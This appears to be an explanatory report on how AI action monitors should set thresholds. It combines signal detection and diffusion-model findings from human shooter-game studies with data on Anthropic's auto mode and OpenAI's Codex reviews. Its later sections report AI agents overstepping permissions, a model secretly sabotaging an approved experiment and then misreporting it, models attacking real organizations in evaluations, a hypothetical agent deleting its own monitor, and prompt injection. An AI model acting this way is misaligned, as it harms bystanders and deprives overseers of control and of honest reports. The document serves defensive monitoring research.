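All four reviewers did worse than a program that rejects every patch. GPT-5.5 did worst, although its probabilities were the most accurate of the four when the prompt left out costs. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 followed their own stated probabilities in 88% to 98% of decisions, and having code apply the cutoff to the same probabilities hardly helped, so failure to apply the cutoff was not the main cause. The loss fell sharply only when the code used probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. Even then, the code accepted at most 2.25% of patches, so it avoided high-cost mistakes mainly by rejecting nearly everything.

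The changes of 13.6 to 16.9 points overstate the effect of the costs, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Kudum and colleagues measured this variation by repeating 40 cases per reviewer. For Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5, changing the costs moved the probability by 3.8, 6.8 and 4.9 points more than repeating the prompt. For DeepSeek the difference was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 6.6, so its movement may have been ordinary variation. For Grok and GPT-5.5, more than half of the movement in these cases would have occurred if the costs had stayed the same. However, random variation is a poor explanation for the losses, because it affects both prompts.

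A second control changed the stated base rate, which should affect the probability. When the prompt said that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, all four reviewers lowered their estimated probability of failure, by 9 to 24 points on average. The control does not show whether they lowered it enough, because half of the test patches failed whatever the prompt said.

In a smaller set of matched cases, the 10:1 prompt lowered the average estimates from DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 by 7 to 10 points, while Grok's average hardly changed. A lower estimate makes a reviewer more likely to accept a patch, even though accepting a bad one does more harm under that prompt.

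One possible explanation is that a model settles on a decision and then states a probability to match. When the card read "clear", Mistral gave a probability of exactly 9.1%, the cutoff stated in the prompt, in 37 of 80 cases, and rejected the patch each time. It never gave that number in the 80 matching cases where the prompt left out the cutoff. Kudum and colleagues cannot tell whether Mistral copied the number, drifted toward it or chose the decision first. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers some support for the last possibility, since it found that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to whether the model goes on to answer or abstain than to whether the answer is right.

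Other experiments suggest that much depends on the model. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small open models decisions such as whether to support a student who might drop out, where unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help costs 1,000. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Including payoffs in the prompt also shifted their probabilities by more than random variation could explain.

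A missing cost leaves the cutoff undefined, but the models rarely detected one. Without reasoning, they correctly identified which costs the prompt gave in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. A monitor's prompt would also leave the cutoff undefined if it emphasized the harm of a missed attack but omitted the cost of interrupting legitimate work.

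Stronger models apply the rule well. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial problems with known answers and asked for the probability and the decision in separate prompts. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 and several other frontier models made no errors when they could reason first. As the evidence became harder to interpret, their losses came mostly from wrong probabilities. When GPT-5.5 was given the probability and only had to choose an action, it reliably chose the right one if it could reason first, but did so in only 87% to 90% of cases if it couldn't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found only small discrepancies between stated beliefs and decisions in the strongest models they tested on medical diagnosis. A fast monitor that answers without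 reasoning is therefore the most likely to misapply costs, though a stronger one may still get the probability wrong.

### Estimating risk first and applying costs in code

Kudum and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps costs out of the model's prompt. The reviewer model outputs only the probability that a patch will fail. Code then corrects that number using results from other projects, combines it with the second model's score, and applies the cutoff.

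With equal costs, this modular system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and had a loss of 0.69 to 0.85 per problem, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. The average loss was 0.073 lower than with the corrected reviewer scores alone. Most of that improvement came from replacing weak reviewers. For DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, the second model's score was about as accurate alone as in combination.

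Code was also better at combining evidence. In another test, the prompt stated how reliable the warning card was. If a card is right 80% of the time, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 4 and a "clear" should divide them by 4. In 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and card reliability, making this adjustment in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to do it.

At a cost ratio of 10:1, however, the modular system accepted no patches, so its loss was the same as that from rejecting everything. This avoided the single prompt's large losses but made the system useless as a reviewer.

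The formula for c explains why. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5, gave the failing patch the higher risk score in 73.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.9. If half of the patches fail and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, β is 0.1 and the best value of c is about −2.6. At that threshold, even a decision rule that used the scores ideally would reject 98% of the good patches.

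The result also depends on the share of patches in the test set that fail. If only 10% failed, β would be 0.9, and the same reviewer could accept about 63% of the good patches. An agent monitor may face the opposite problem. Harm is so rare that the best policy for a weak monitor may be never to raise an alarm. In both cases, only better evidence would help.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when models judged their own answers. Models earned 1 point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost everything. Applying the right cutoff in code to their stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models on the hardest questions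 at high penalties. All ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because they were overconfident and a cutoff in code can't correct wrong probabilities.

Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed when the penalty did, which seems to conflict with Kudum's result. But they compared averages, and an average can stay about the same while individual estimates move up and down, as Grok's did. Judging one's own answers is also a different task from reviewing a patch.

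Designers can also build costs into a monitor's training, for example by penalizing misses ten times as heavily as false alarms. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that if training worked perfectly, this would lead to the same decisions as training without costs and adjusting the cutoff afterwards. In practice, developers also discourage extreme predictions during training, and cost weights can then lead a model to give similar scores to cases it should keep apart, a distinction that no later cutoff can recover. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, leaving costs out of training is at least as good as including them, whatever costs people later apply, but warns that some common weightings may not meet those conditions.

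Gans's argument is strongest when costs are disputed or likely to change. But when people struggle to turn a probability into the right decision, a model with built-in costs may serve them better. That exception may apply to people who review flagged actions, but not to a program that applies a cutoff automatically.

Keeping the probability separate also lets one monitor work with several cutoffs. Suppose it gives a 1% chance of being unwanted to each of two deletions, one of shared data and one of a temporary folder. If wrongly deleting the shared data would be as bad as 1,000 false alarms, that deletion should be blocked. If wrongly deleting the folder would be only as bad as 10, that deletion should run. Stopping the agent has different consequences from blocking one action, so it needs its own cutoff. A score for "how harmful this looks" is less useful here because it may already combine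 probability with severity, in which case weighting it by severity would count severity twice.

### Who sets the costs

If nobody sets the costs explicitly, they depend on the model's own tendencies. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the cost ratios implied by four models' decisions in medical diagnosis tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* When the prompt stated a ratio, the models' implied ratios usually moved toward it, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort.

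The models also described their own trade-offs poorly. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's self-reported costs accounted for 58% of its decisions, while the costs inferred from its behaviour accounted for 75%. Designers should therefore infer a monitor's trade-off from its decisions.

Written policies also set costs, but imprecisely. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked four small commercial models to judge records of agents' behaviour under strict and lenient versions of a safety policy. The strict version might prohibit "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Changing from strict to lenient reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also reversed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did, although not for GPT-5.6 Sol, a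 larger model. The same change in wording can therefore change the costs by very different amounts in different models.

Choosing the costs is harder when the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A tinnitus patient is harmed both by trying a useless treatment and by missing a useful one, so it makes sense to ask the patient how bad each would be. With an agent, a false alarm mostly harms the user, while a miss may harm people who have never used the agent.

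The request to "clean up old branches" can serve as an example, with invented numbers. A mistaken block wastes two minutes of the user's time. Mistakenly deleting the shared branches wastes an hour of the user's time and three hours for each of five colleagues. The cutoff for blocking is 2/62, or about 3%, if only the user's time counts, and 2/962, or about 0.2%, if everyone's does. A 1% chance that the deletion is unwanted falls between these cutoffs, so the monitor would let the deletion run under the first and block it under the second.

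The developer has other incentives. Users who lose time to false alarms can complain or switch to a competitor, while an outsider whose data leaked may never learn which agent was responsible. That pushes the threshold up, although a public disaster would also hurt the developer, which pushes it down. Some of the developer's concern about false alarms serves everyone, because users may turn off a monitor that raises too many, and then it can't catch anything.

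Users could reasonably set the costs for harm that falls only on them, such as losing their own files, while their organization or the developer sets a minimum cost for harm to others. A user could then accept more risk to a personal project without exposing colleagues to more risk. The monitor would need to estimate who would be harmed as well as how likely harm is.

Adding up losses across people is a contestable choice. The formula treats 1,000 two-minute interruptions as equal to one loss of 33 hours, even if the interruptions are spread over 1,000 people and the loss falls on one. Someone who thinks large losses to one person deserve extra weight can raise the cost of a miss, which lowers the cutoff. If a monitor sometimes lets harmful actions run, its threshold implies a number for the harm, even though some people may object to putting a number on certain harms at all. Stating the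 ratio openly gives the people who bear the harm a specific number to dispute.

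## Deciding under a deadline

The formulas for setting a threshold treat the evidence as fixed, but a judge with more time can usually gather more. A player in the shooter game has less than a second to look, and a monitor has to rule on a command while the agent waits. A short deadline can make a judge worse at telling cases apart and can also give an irrelevant cue more influence over the answer.

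### A face, then a gun or a tool

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task. A Black or White face flashes on a screen for a fifth of a second, then a gun or a hand tool appears briefly, and the participant presses a key to identify the object. The face does not predict which object will follow, but participants still identified guns faster after a Black face than after a White one. When Payne gave them only half a second to answer, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

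Payne analysed the errors with process dissociation, a method from memory research. It assumes that with probability C the participant's controlled processing succeeds, so that the object itself determines the answer and the answer is right. When control fails, the participant answers "gun" with probability A, whatever the object is. A is the automatic component, and it can differ between Black and White faces. This gives two equations:

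share of guns called "gun" = C + (1 − C)A

share of tools called "gun" = (1 − C)A

The left-hand sides are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Subtracting the false-alarm equation from the hit equation shows that C is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A is then the false-alarm rate divided by 1 − C.

In an invented example, A is 0.6 after Black faces and 0.5 after White faces, and a deadline halves C from 0.8 to 0.4.

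| | Hits, Black faces | False alarms, Black faces | Hits, White faces | False alarms, White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline (C = 0.8) | 92% | 12% | 90% | 10% |
| Deadline (C = 0.4) | 76% | 36% | 70% | 30% |

The racial gap in false alarms triples, from 2 points to 6, although neither value of A has changed. Payne found this pattern, with the deadline lowering the controlled component and leaving the automatic one unchanged. On this account, time pressure made people fall back more often on their tendency to see guns after Black faces, but did not strengthen the tendency itself.

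In a signal detection analysis of the same invented numbers, the deadline cuts d' from about 2.6 to 1.1 and widens the gap between the criteria (c) for Black and White faces from 0.12 to 0.17. An analyst using c would conclude that the deadline had increased the bias, while one using A would conclude that it had not. The conclusions differ because the two methods make different assumptions about how errors arise, and hit and false-alarm rates at a single threshold can't show which assumptions are right.

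### Two response windows

Time had a similar effect in the shooter game. Correll and colleagues gave players 850 milliseconds to respond in their first study and 630 in their second. Each cell below gives the figure for Black men first.

| Black / White targets | 850 ms window | 630 ms window |
|---|---|---|
| Time to shoot an armed man | 544 / 554 ms | 451 / 449 ms |
| Time to hold fire on an unarmed man | 634 / 623 ms | 523 / 513 ms |
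| Misses | 2% / 4% | 7% / 12% |
| False alarms | 7% / 6% | 16% / 12% |
| Sensitivity d' | 3.30 / 3.28 | 2.48 / 2.47 |

With the longer window, bias appeared mainly in speed, but with the shorter one it appeared in errors, and the differences in speed were no longer statistically significant. But even with the longer window, players had a slightly lower criterion for Black men, by 0.08 compared with 0.27 with the shorter window.

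In the second study, Correll and colleagues changed the window, but they also paid players according to their points, raised the penalty for a late answer from 10 points to 50, and left out five players who were late more than 10 times in 80 trials. Even with these differences, the comparison raises a problem for signal detection theory. The theory uses only people's choices, not how long they take, so it cannot explain why the same bias would show up in speed in one study and in errors in another.

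### How evidence builds up

The diffusion model predicts both choices and response times. It assumes that a player in the shooter game starts with a level of evidence between two boundaries, an upper one for "shoot" and a lower one for "don't shoot", and decides when the level reaches either one. Each moment of looking adds a little evidence, which on average moves the level up if the object is a gun and down if it is not. The average speed of this movement is the drift rate. Because the evidence is noisy, the level fluctuates and sometimes reaches the wrong boundary. The total response time also includes the time needed to take in the picture and press the button.

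With a deadline, the player has to set the boundaries closer together. The level then reaches a boundary sooner, but a short run of misleading noise is more likely to push it to the wrong one.

If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries, the predictions are simple. Call the distance between the boundaries a and the drift rate toward the correct boundary v, in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second. Then

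share of correct decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

average decision time in seconds = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 toward 1.

Suppose v is 2 for White men, armed or unarmed. For Black men, race adds 0.3 in the direction of "shoot", so v is 2.3 when they are armed and 1.7 when they are not. The boundaries and the starting point are the same for everyone. The two boundary distances in the table, 1.36 and 1, are close to researchers' estimates for the 850 and 630 millisecond windows.

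| Black / White targets | Boundaries 1.36 apart | Boundaries 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time, armed | 271 / 298 ms | 178 / 190 ms |
| Decision time, unarmed | 328 / 298 ms | 203 / 190 ms |
| Misses | 4.2% / 6.2% | 9.1% / 11.9% |
| False alarms | 9.0% / 6.2% | 15.4% / 11.9% |

Moving the boundaries closer cuts the racial difference in speed by more than half and widens the difference in errors, even though race has the same effect on the evidence (0.3) in both columns. The differences in this example go in the same direction as in Correll's results but are smaller.

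In both columns, d' is almost the same for Black and White men, while c is 0.16 to 0.19 lower for Black men. An analyst using signal detection theory would therefore conclude that only the criterion shifted, even though the example keeps the boundaries and starting point fixed and varies how fast evidence builds up.

### Race and the rate of accumulation

Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, fitted the diffusion model to four sets of data from the game, with 318 students in all. In none of the four did players start closer to the "shoot" boundary for Black men, as they should have if race made them "trigger happy". Players did start somewhat closer to "shoot" overall, as the game's points encouraged them to.

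Race changed the drift rate. In three of the four data sets, evidence for shooting built up faster when an armed man was Black, and in two, evidence for holding fire built up more slowly when an unarmed man was Black. In the combined data, the effect was clear for guns but uncertain for other objects. Correll's group had also found in 2015, using a simpler version of the analysis, that race affected how evidence built up.

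In the data set with the 850 millisecond window, players showed a strong racial bias in speed, but a signal detection analysis showed no clear difference in the criterion, c. If anything, players needed slightly more evidence to shoot Black men. A researcher who looked only at c would have missed the bias in speed.

Another of the experiments shows how c can mislead. Pleskac and colleagues blurred the object in half of the pictures. Misses rose from 9% to 13%, but false alarms fell from 12% to 10%. In the signal detection analysis, this appeared as a higher criterion with no clear loss of sensitivity. In the diffusion model, blurring mainly weakened the evidence from guns, and other objects apparently looked a little less like guns. The players had less to go on but were no more cautious. Removing part of a monitor's input could likewise lower its scores for both harmful and harmless actions,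 and the designer might mistake the result for a stricter standard of evidence.

These findings fit better with the explanation that every Black man looks slightly more threatening to players of the shooter game. They challenge the original reading, that players see the same thing whatever the man's race but demand less evidence before shooting if he is Black. However, Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that players might compare each momentary impression with a standard before counting it for or against shooting, and use a lower standard for Black men. That would also be a criterion shift, but applied throughout the decision instead of once at the end, and the data do not show which explanation is right.

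The estimated distance between the boundaries fell from 1.36 with a time limit of 850 milliseconds to 1.10 at 750 and about 1 at 630, as the model predicts. Drift rates were also weaker under shorter limits, so players under pressure both stopped sooner and gathered worse evidence per moment.

The results also weaken one of the findings about context. Correll's group had reported that threatening backgrounds lower the criterion for White men. Pleskac and colleagues varied the backgrounds in three experiments and found an effect on the boundaries in one, on the drift rate for guns in another, and on the drift rate for other objects in the third. They doubt that players use the neighbourhood as a reliable cue.

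If race affects the evidence itself, more time reduces the number of biased errors without removing their source. In the invented example, players with wide boundaries still shoot 9% of unarmed Black men and 6% of unarmed White men. For the same reason, if a monitor scores actions higher because they happen in a folder named "exploits", giving it more time may not remove the bias, but hiding the folder's name would.

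### Information that arrives before the decision

Police officers often know something about a suspect before they see him. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac showed players a short message before each picture to simulate information from a dispatcher. The message always gave the man's race and sex correctly. On half of the trials it also described him as armed, which was true 75% of the time. When the message didn't mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. Players had 650 milliseconds to respond.

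Without any message, students shot 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed White men, and in the model the difference again came from the drift rate. The officers' errors showed no significant racial bias, but they started slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men. They also set wider boundaries than the students and accumulated evidence faster, so the starting point affected the outcome less. With the messages, racial bias disappeared from both groups' errors and from the model's estimates.

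A message that gave only the man's race also implied that he was probably unarmed, so Johnson and colleagues cannot be sure that knowing his race in advance was what removed the bias.

Students and officers shot more unarmed men when a message falsely said the man was armed. Students shot 29% of unarmed men after such a message and 19% when the message mentioned no weapon. For officers, the figures were 22% and 13%. True information that a man was armed helped about as much as false information hurt, cutting the share of armed men whom students failed to shoot from 33% to 19%.

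These rates imply that the students' criterion was about 0.4 lower after an "armed" message, with little change in d'. The best shift for base rates of 75% and 25% would have been about 1.6, so the students again adjusted far too little. More surprisingly, in the diffusion model the "armed" message changed how fast evidence built up and moved the starting point slightly away from "shoot", perhaps because players tried to correct for a message they did not fully trust. Several said they had tried to ignore the message, but it still affected their errors.

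In a separate experiment, Johnson and colleagues changed the points for each outcome. Rewarding shooting moved the starting point toward "shoot", as expected, but it also changed the drift rates, so the points affected how people read the evidence as well as how much they required. Kudum and colleagues found something similar in language models, whose estimates of a patch's risk changed when only the stakes in the prompt were different.

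Johnson's paper opens with the death of Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol whom a police officer shot within seconds of arriving. The person who called the police had said that the gun was "probably fake", but the dispatcher did not pass this on. Johnson and colleagues suggest that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and pass the answer on to officers. A designer who passes one monitor's warning to another monitor could likewise include how often such warnings turn out to be right.

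### A one-word filter, then reasoning

A monitor has limited time and computation to judge each action. Developers want most actions to run without a noticeable wait, and reasoning at length about every command would be slow and expensive. Anthropic's auto mode therefore reasons only about actions that a quick check has flagged.

This first stage outputs one word and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and makes the final decision. This second pass takes less computation because almost all the input is already cached.

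Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real agent actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

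For the overeager actions, adding the second stage raises d' from about 2.9 to 3.6, so it seems to separate the cases better. It also raises c from about −0.07 to 0.85, which means that blocking an action takes much stronger evidence. On the synthetic attempts, d' rises by a similar amount, from about 3.5 to 4.2.

The first stage missed only three or four of the 52 overeager actions, and the full system missed about nine, so the measured increase in misses from adding the second stage is based on five or six actions.

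The gain in d' also depends on the assumption that harmful and harmless scores spread equally widely. Suppose Anthropic had kept only the first stage and raised its threshold until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. With equal spreads, it would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions, compared with 83% for both stages together. If harmful scores spread twice as widely as harmless ones, it would have caught about 81%, and the second stage's reasoning would have added almost nothing.

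Process dissociation gives yet another answer, which is that the second stage changes only the monitor's readiness to block. By its formula, C falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83, while the automatic tendency to block falls from 0.56 to 0.02. To settle the question directly, one could run the first stage with a stricter threshold, so that it has the same false-alarm rate as the full system, and compare the hit rates.

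The second stage never sees what the first stage clears, so the full system can't catch anything the first stage misses. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because a false alarm at that point only uses some extra computation. Auto mode's quick check can allow an action on its own but can't block one, so it has only one of the diffusion model's two boundaries. Since nearly all actions are harmless, quick approvals alone save most of the time that quick decisions could save.

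More reasoning does not help with every error, and a monitor that misjudges what counts as permission can keep making that mistake however long it reasons. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

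### When time runs out

The shooter game penalized late answers and left them out of the analysis. A monitor's designer has to decide what happens to an action when its review is late. In OpenAI's Codex, a review that times out counts as a refusal, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

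Refusing on a timeout is the safer default, because otherwise an attacker could get a command through by making it slow to review. But it adds false alarms that raising the threshold would not remove. If 1 in 200 reviews of harmless actions timed out, refusing them all would add about half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate, more than auto mode's entire rate of 0.4%. A faster reviewer or a longer time limit would prevent these false alarms.

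Rules made in advance can also save time, because nobody has to judge familiar cases under pressure. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets the agent reach network addresses on an approved list, blocks others, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

### Checking before the action or after the session

A review after the work is done can take minutes and draw on the results of each command and on patterns that emerge only over many steps. OpenAI's automated code reviewer examines finished changes, and OpenAI found that letting it search the whole codebase and run code improved both its recall (the hit rate) and its precision. Lowering a threshold normally raises recall and reduces precision, so an improvement in both suggests that the reviewer got better at telling good code from bad.

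The drawback is that a late review can only limit harm that has already happened. How much that matters depends on whether someone can undo the action. Auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps the old text and the user can review the changes later. But if the agent sends a password to a stranger, the owner can replace the password but can't undo whatever the stranger did with it in the meantime. Saving a copy of a folder before the agent deletes it makes the deletion reversible, so a slow check can replace a fast one.

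A monitor can also hold an action while it looks more closely. This option is missing from the shooter game, where a player who hesitates has simply run out of time. The cost calculation shows when holding is worthwhile. Without a further check, the monitor would choose the cheaper of letting the action run and blocking it. So the most that a further check can save is the smaller of these two amounts:

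probability of harm × cost of a miss

probability of no harm × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm loses two minutes, a miss loses 2,000 minutes, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. After auto mode's first stage clears an action, the chance of harm is about 1 in 140,000, and even a perfect further check would save less than a second on average. After the first stage flags an action, the chance is about 0.11%. This is close to the cutoff for blocking, so allowing and blocking would each lose about two minutes on average, and a perfect check would be worth a delay of nearly that long. Real checks make mistakes, so they are worth shorter delays. Holding an action for a further check is most valuable near the cutoff, and at a 99.9% chance of harm the monitor should block without waiting.

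This assumes that the pause does no damage. Holding a command to delete old files usually causes only a delay. Holding the second half of a database update could leave the records inconsistent, and holding an urgent security fix leaves the system exposed. In such cases the monitor should check the whole sequence before the first step runs, or hold the agent only at points where stopping is safe.

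### Why a short budget is not the same as pressure

When Correll's group shortened the response window in the shooter game, d' fell from 3.3 to 2.5. In auto mode, d' is about 0.7 lower in the quick stage than in the full system, though the similar size is a coincidence. The average criterion across Black and White men hardly changed in the shooter game, going from −0.13 to −0.11, but auto mode's criterion is 0.92 lower in the quick stage, which its designers instructed to lean toward blocking.

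The causes also differ. A player under a deadline may be frightened, may already be moving a finger toward a button, or may choose to stop early by setting closer boundaries. None of this applies to a model that must answer in one word, which does about the same amount of computation on an easy command as on a hard one of the same length. When the model can reason first, it writes intermediate steps that it can use in its answer, but these may not add up like the independent glimpses in the diffusion model, because an early mistake may shape everything that follows. Response time also depends on the length of the model's text and on how busy the servers are, so a designer cannot treat it as a measure of doubt without testing that first.

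People can also get worse at catching problems over a session, while a model may not. Hyrax attributes the testers' falling catch rate in Anthropic's study to approval fatigue, and auto mode showed no such decline.

The human experiments are most useful here for suggesting what to check. A designer who shortens a monitor's budget should remeasure its d' and c at the new budget, count timeouts separately, and repeat the test with an irrelevant cue, such as the folder's name. A cue that has little effect when the monitor can reason may have a much larger one when the monitor has to answer in one word.

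## Telling malicious actions from confused ones

A single suspicion score mixes the question of whether an action would do harm that the user has not agreed to with the question of why the agent is taking it. An agent that uploads a file of passwords to a stranger's server does the same damage whether it misread its instructions or meant to steal the passwords, but the right way to deal with the agent afterwards may depend on which it was.

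When Anthropic re-graded the sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, it used one scale for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Neither scale measures why the agent acted. An agent that went too far in trying to help and an agent under an attacker's control would both score low on explicitness.

### Four causes of the same command

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

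- Overeager help. The agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens.
- Honest mistakes. The agent misjudges what its action will affect. An agent told to "cancel my job" tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.
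- Planted instructions, or prompt injection. Text in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent toward an attacker's goal. A file might tell it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation".
- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote in its account of building auto mode that it did not see misaligned models in practice, so the best examples come from simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes one in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent in an AI lab, objected to an approved experiment. The model reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it, so it planted a file of zeros that made the experiment do nothing and then reported a normal run. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly.

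A monitor that sees only a command cannot determine why the agent issued it. For example, an agent that uploads a settings file containing passwords to an outside address may be seeking a colleague's help with debugging, mistaking the address for one the company owns, following a planted instruction, or saving the passwords for later use.

An action is malicious if it serves an attacker or a hidden goal, and confused if the agent is being overeager or has made a mistake. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may be confused, because it mistakes the text for a genuine request. Its action still counts as malicious for monitoring purposes, since the attacker can plant more instructions.

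### When the cause changes the response

Anthropic's defence against all four causes is to block the action. Sending passwords to an outside address, for example, conflicts with what the user asked for, whatever the cause. A monitor that blocked only actions that showed signs of bad intent would let honest mistakes through, and a capable malicious agent would hide those signs.

The cause of an action matters more once the monitor has blocked it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a research post about investigating models' motives, describes a hypothetical agent that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should prevent a repeat if the agent was only trying to make a program faster, but an agent that was deliberately escaping oversight would find a way around it.

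A confused agent can continue working after being corrected. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Halting the agent would have lost its other work for no benefit.

The cost calculation for two outcomes extends to three possible states of an action and three responses. These invented costs are in minutes:

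| | Allow | Block and explain | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Confused | 1,000 | 2 | 30 |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 400 | 30 |

The command does 1,000 minutes of harm whether the agent is confused or malicious. After a block, a harmless or confused agent loses two minutes and finds another way to do the task. A malicious agent tries another route and succeeds 40% of the time, so the expected harm is 400 minutes. Halting always takes 30 minutes, because someone has to examine the session and restart the work.

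Multiplying each cost by the probability of its state gives the expected cost of each response:

| Harmless / confused / malicious | Allow | Block and explain | Halt | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% / 0.09% / 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 30 | Allow |
| 50% / 49% / 1% | 500 | 6 | 30 | Block |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 500 | 42 | 30 | Halt |

The last two actions are equally likely to be harmful, so "50% chance of harm" alone is not enough information to choose correctly between blocking and halting. With these losses, halting has a lower expected loss than blocking when the chance of malice exceeds about 7%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between harmless and confused.

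Whether a harmful action comes from confusion or malice has little effect on the choice between allowing and blocking it. Blocking would be worthwhile above a 0.2% chance of harm if all harmful actions were confused, and above 0.33% if all were malicious. Anthropic's argument that the cause doesn't matter for blocking holds up well in this example.

Investigating the cause before halting can still be worthwhile. For the action with a 10% chance of malice, a perfect investigation would lead to a halt only when the agent was malicious. That would lower the expected loss from 30 minutes to about 5, so the investigation would be worth up to 25 minutes.

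The cutoff for halting depends heavily on how often a malicious agent succeeds after being blocked. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic harmful actions, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier it still missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns that this rate does not describe real traffic. Suppose, though, that each new attempt had an independent 7% chance of success. With two more attempts, the agent would succeed 13.5% of the time, and the cutoff would rise to about 21%. With 20 more attempts, it would succeed 77% of the time, and the cutoff would fall below 4%. An agent that learned from each refusal would succeed more often.

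### What the user authorized

Whether an action is harmful often depends on permission. Deleting a branch, for example, is routine if its owner asked for it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, as in the "clean up the PR" case, auto mode detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had given permission.

The classifier sometimes read a general request like that one too broadly, and sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. In both cases it found something that looked like approval and did not check whether the approval covered everything the action would affect. It made these mistakes even though, under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order.

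A better detector of malicious agents would not have caught these actions, because the error was about what the user wanted, not the agent's motives. A lower threshold might not have caught them either, because the classifier will give even a very dangerous action a low score if it rates the user's consent as very likely.

For some actions, Anthropic's auto mode no longer takes the user's consent into account. Its classifier is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents misses caused by misjudged consent, but it makes every legitimate transfer of this kind a false alarm.

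In other cases, the request and the action plainly don't match. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The monitor could block that without knowing why the agent chose it.

### What the agent had been told

False information can make a well-meaning agent behave like an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The models' task was to break into fictional machines and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

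The models' actions alone looked malicious, while their instructions suggested confusion. But they reacted differently as signs emerged that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued every time. In two runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had noted that this would be a real attack on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year 2026 on the systems' clocks looked staged.
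- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. False instructions also explain Opus 4.7's behaviour less well once it had recognized a real company.

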